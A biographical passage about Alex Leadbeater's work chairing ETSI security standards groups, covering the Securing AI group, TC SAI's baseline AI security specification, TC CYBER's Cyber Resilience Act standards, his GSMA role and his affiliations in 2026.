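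A standards group also has a practical reason to concentrate on security. Cadzow, who chairs the successor committee, argued in his 2024 slides that every requirement in a standard should be unambiguous and testable, and that a requirement for ethics is unlikely to be either. His argument is persuasive for broad moral principles but less so for narrower questions. For example, a tester can measure whether a lender's system treats two groups differently once someone has decided what difference is acceptable.

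Leadbeater also pointed out that browser makers and others publish some details of how their blocking tools work to be transparent with users. Attackers can study those details and have no obligation to publish anything in return. He did not propose abandoning transparency, and he expected attackers to improve in response to each improvement in defence.

### AI with wide access

Leadbeater told Cybersecurity Magazine that the threats around AI products were not well understood. He warned that the harm is relatively contained when an attacker compromises one user, but that nothing could be more catastrophic than someone hacking an algorithm "which has access to everything".

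An AI system with access to everything is a serious risk if an attacker takes it over, as is a human administrator's account with the same access. In both cases, a company can reduce the harm by restricting what the system or account can reach. AI adds another risk because many products may depend on the same model, so a single poisoned model can affect all of them. Leadbeater raised this possibility when he asked what poisoning one algorithm would do to a larger set of products or services.

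Leadbeater also expected AI systems to go wrong without an attacker. In the same interview he mentioned "AI losing the plot", by which he meant doing something unexpected, and predicted more embarrassing headlines about chatbots. This is the closest he is known to have come to discussing AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He has made no known public statements on alignment itself, on humans losing control of AI, or on the risk that AI could cause human extinction.

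His group also largely left these subjects alone. It wrote in its threat ontology that AI with general, human-level intelligence was likely to be "decades away at least", and it limited its analysis to systems built for specific tasks. The group was originally formed out of concern that machines might act against people by design or through malice, which did not clearly include machines that do so because training gave them goals nobody intended. Leadbeater's silence may simply reflect this remit, and it is not good evidence of what he thinks about the larger risks.

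## After the Securing AI group: GSMA, TC CYBER and the present position

Leadbeater left BT for GSMA in January 2023. The next month, the Securing AI group's members elected Scott Cadzow of the consultancy Cadzow Communications as their new chair at their 17th meeting, according to ETSI (2023). ETSI's notice exists in two versions, dated 17 and 22 February, so the vote probably took place by 17 February. Neither version mentions Leadbeater or gives a reason for the change. His new job is the most obvious explanation, though he kept the chair of TC CYBER after leaving BT, and apparently that of SA3-LI too.

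The outdated biography from Cybersecurity Magazine accompanied a podcast promoting an October 2023 conference, months after both changes.

Cadzow wanted the group to become the EU's centre of excellence for securing AI, and he expected the forthcoming AI Act to create new requirements for standards. In ETSI's announcement, the "S" in SAI could also stand for safe, societal and suitable. Leadbeater had described security as a layer beneath ethics, but Cadzow took a broader view of the group's remit and included safety and social effects in its work. He later argued that a requirement for ethics is hard to test, which suggests that this wider remit was difficult to turn into standards.

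### From industry group to technical committee

ETSI then set up a Technical Committee on Securing Artificial Intelligence (TC SAI), which first met in December 2023 and took over the earlier group's work programme, including its unfinished report on security testing. Unlike the earlier group, the committee could draft formal European Standards.

Cadzow, not Leadbeater, has chaired TC SAI since its first meeting. In a 2026 flyer, ETSI lists him as chair, with George Sharkov, Alec Brusilovsky and Tieyan Li as vice-chairs. Li, of Huawei, had been second vice-chair of the Securing AI group under Leadbeater. The committee has kept the group's three original aims and added a fourth, addressing the effects of AI on society and safety.

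In 2025 the committee published TS 104 223, a specification of baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Its 13 principles cover five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. ETSI announced a European Standard on the same subject, EN 304 223, in January 2026. The flyer still describes the specification as going through approval, so ETSI probably wrote that passage before the announcement.

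Unlike the reports of Leadbeater's time, a baseline specification sets requirements for developers that a customer or an assessor can check. TS 104 223 also has a slightly wider scope because it covers retiring a system, whereas the eight stages in the group's first problem statement ended with updating a finished model.

The early reports plausibly helped, since someone had to describe the threats before anyone could write requirements against them. It is unknown how much credit Leadbeater deserves for that, and no known record connects him with the drafting of TS 104 223 or EN 304 223. ETSI credits Colin Whorlow of the UK's NCSC with convening the group, so the idea for it was not Leadbeater's alone and may not have been his at all.

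Leadbeater has made no known public statement on AI since he stopped chairing the group. The closest is a passage in ETSI's *Technical Committee (TC) CYBER (cybersecurity) Activity Report 2023*, which lists generative AI, virtualisation and cloud computing as technologies that bring "specific security challenges". The report names him as chair, but it describes the committee's work and is not his own statement. For the AI session at its Security Conference in October 2026, ETSI scheduled Cadzow to speak on EN 304 223 as a baseline for agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and then to lead a panel with speakers from Ericsson, Microsoft and Red Hat.

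### Questioning the industry at GSMA

Leadbeater's public work for GSMA has mostly concerned the security of mobile networks and devices. In September 2023 he spoke and moderated a session at the association's security summit in Las Vegas. The session covered network intrusion, abuse of access and attacks on availability, according to GSMA's *MWC23 Las Vegas Security Summit Catch up*.

He had a larger part at Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in March 2025, where he moderated two of the four sessions of the security summit. One was on mobile devices and the other on sharing information about attackers. In the second, Leadbeater asked one of the speakers, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, to grade the telecom sector's security. Whitehouse answered "C+ at best", as the analyst firm HardenStance reported in *MWC25* (2025).

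Whitehouse said the industry suffered from optimism bias and was not keeping up with attackers, who were getting into operators' networks through default passwords and poor configurations. HardenStance thought the grade would sound harsh only to people who had not heard of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against telecom operators. The complaint about passwords is awkward for the industry because TC CYBER had banned universal default passwords five years earlier in its standard for consumer devices such as baby monitors and light switches.

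HardenStance estimated that about 400 of the more than 100,000 people at the congress heard the exchange, and it found no news coverage two weeks later. GSMA's figure of over 940 is for the whole day's summit. In its account of the session, GSMA's *MWC25 blog* reported Whitehouse's criticism but left out the grade.

Leadbeater is quoted there only once, reminding the panel that "We are not here to admire the problem". The panel discussed sharing intelligence faster as the solution. Stuart Wiggins of the security company CrowdStrike said that the shortest time from a break-in to the theft of data had fallen from just over two minutes to 51 seconds. At that speed, a warning passed between acquaintances at two operators will usually arrive too late. GSMA runs a threat data exchange, T-ISAC, but only a quarter of its members actively take part. Jonas Walker of Fortinet, another security company,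 blamed lawyers, who tend to refuse when a security team asks to share information outside the company. Whitehouse wanted legal mechanisms and automated exchange to replace personal trust, which he said does not scale.

### Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act

TC CYBER's biggest job since 2023 has been the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which was still a plan when Leadbeater spoke about it in 2021. The act now sets mandatory security requirements for hardware and software throughout their lifecycles and applies to all connected products with digital elements (ETSI, 2025). Manufacturers need standards that turn those general duties into something an engineer can build and test.

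During 2023, before the law was final, the committee commented on the European Commission's draft request for standards and compared the proposed law with existing standards to find gaps, according to its activity report. It expected EN 303 645, the consumer device standard, to form a key part of ETSI's response to the request. It was then revising that standard, using feedback from manufacturers and test laboratories, and extending its data protection provisions.

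The new work consists of horizontal standards, which apply across many kinds of product, and vertical standards, which each cover one kind. ETSI is collaborating with CEN and CENELEC on the horizontal standards. TC CYBER is writing 18 vertical standards, according to a 2026 ETSI flyer, though ETSI counted 19 in October 2025. These cover products where a compromise would do particular harm, such as anti-virus software, smart home assistants, connected toys and password managers, where a flaw could expose all of the owner's accounts.

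Sandra Feliciano chairs the working group that drafts these standards, with George Sharkov and Simon Phipps as vice-chairs. She told IoT Insider that the group was created because of the Commission's request. Leadbeater chairs the parent committee and, according to ETSI's organisation chart, co-chairs with Feliciano a separate ETSI body for the request. He therefore has a formal share in steering the work, but Feliciano's group does the day-to-day drafting.

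Vertical standards go product by product, whereas Leadbeater had preferred to certify manufacturers because he distrusted one-off tests. But the law's duties fit his argument well, because they last for the whole life of the product and a manufacturer can't meet them with a single test before launch.

TC CYBER also took on smaller subjects. In January 2024 it published guidance for designers on coercive control, in which someone uses connected devices to monitor or dominate another person, often a partner. Most security standards are written to protect a device's owner from strangers, but in these cases the owner may be the attacker. ETSI said that standards bodies worldwide had given the problem very little attention.

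By early 2024, TC CYBER was working with GSMA on a possible certification scheme based on TC CYBER's protection profile for smartphones. Leadbeater therefore chaired the committee that wrote the requirements while working for the association that might use them. This kind of overlap is common in standards work, where most members are organisations with an interest in the result.

### The Security Conference and the Fellowship

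Leadbeater has also led ETSI's annual Security Conference, a free four-day event at the institute's headquarters in Sophia Antipolis. According to ETSI, he gave one of the opening messages in 2024 and chaired the first session, on global cybersecurity. He chaired the programme committee for the October 2025 conference, which drew over 250 participants. ETSI (2025) reported that speakers presented labelling schemes from Germany, the UK, Singapore and Japan, all based on EN 303 645. The second day included a discussion of security risks from AI and the lack of initial safeguards.

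ETSI made Leadbeater a Fellow at its General Assembly on 26 March 2025, together with Serge Raes, who had worked on radio standards and patents. ETSI's citation mentions his support for law enforcement obligations since the arrival of 3G, the four security groups he chaired at the same time, his conference work and his representation of ETSI in regulatory discussions. It also credits him with "a key role in driving major cybersecurity standardization efforts" in TC CYBER, Securing AI and NFV.

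This is the clearest official recognition of his work on AI security, but it is brief, and citations for honours are not written to apportion credit. ETSI named no report, requirement or technical idea as his. The wording is consistent with his main contribution having been to chair groups and keep their work moving, as the minutes and announcements from earlier years also suggest.

### His posts in 2026

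Leadbeater still chairs TC CYBER. ETSI's organisation chart listed him as chair on 15 November 2026, and the committee's 2026 flyer also lists him in that post. The latest record of him as chair of SA3-LI is in minutes from November 2025.

His employer is harder to establish. An ETSI speaker page still listed him as Technical Security Director at GSMA in July 2026, while the November chart gives his affiliation as Maketh Secure Limited. ETSI had already used the Maketh Secure affiliation in TC CYBER's activity report for 2023, which dates from early 2024, and GSMA still presented him as its Technical Security Director in March 2025. The two affiliations therefore overlapped for at least a year, so the 2026 entries alone don't show that he changed jobs between July and November.

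The difference may arise because the chart records the organisation through which a person takes part in ETSI, which need not be their main employer. Feliciano is also listed under two organisations, Aestas Insignis in the chart and the Polytechnic Institute of Porto on the 2026 conference page. No known source explains what Maketh Secure does or how Leadbeater is connected with it, so this explanation is a guess.

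The conference page does not make clear which year's committee it lists. In June 2026 ETSI listed "Alex Leadbeater, GSMA, Programme Committee Chair" on the page, under a heading of thanks to the 2025 committee. But several of the names differ from those ETSI had published for that committee. For example, Feliciano and Michaela Klopstra of Accenture are new, and Samim Ahmadi of EY is missing. The list may therefore be the 2026 committee under an old heading, in which case Leadbeater was chairing it again.

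GSMA's *MWC26 Barcelona Security Summit* (2026) does not list Leadbeater as a speaker or moderator. GSMA had cut the summit from a full day to half a day, so his absence is only weak evidence that he had left. The July speaker page is also weak evidence, because its text nearly matches the biography GSMA used in 2023. A second speaker page, which ETSI had online in June 2026, is somewhat stronger evidence. It gives his GSMA title above the text of the Fellowship citation, so it dates from after March 2025. He probably still held the GSMA post in mid-2026, but no source confirms that he held it at the end of the year.
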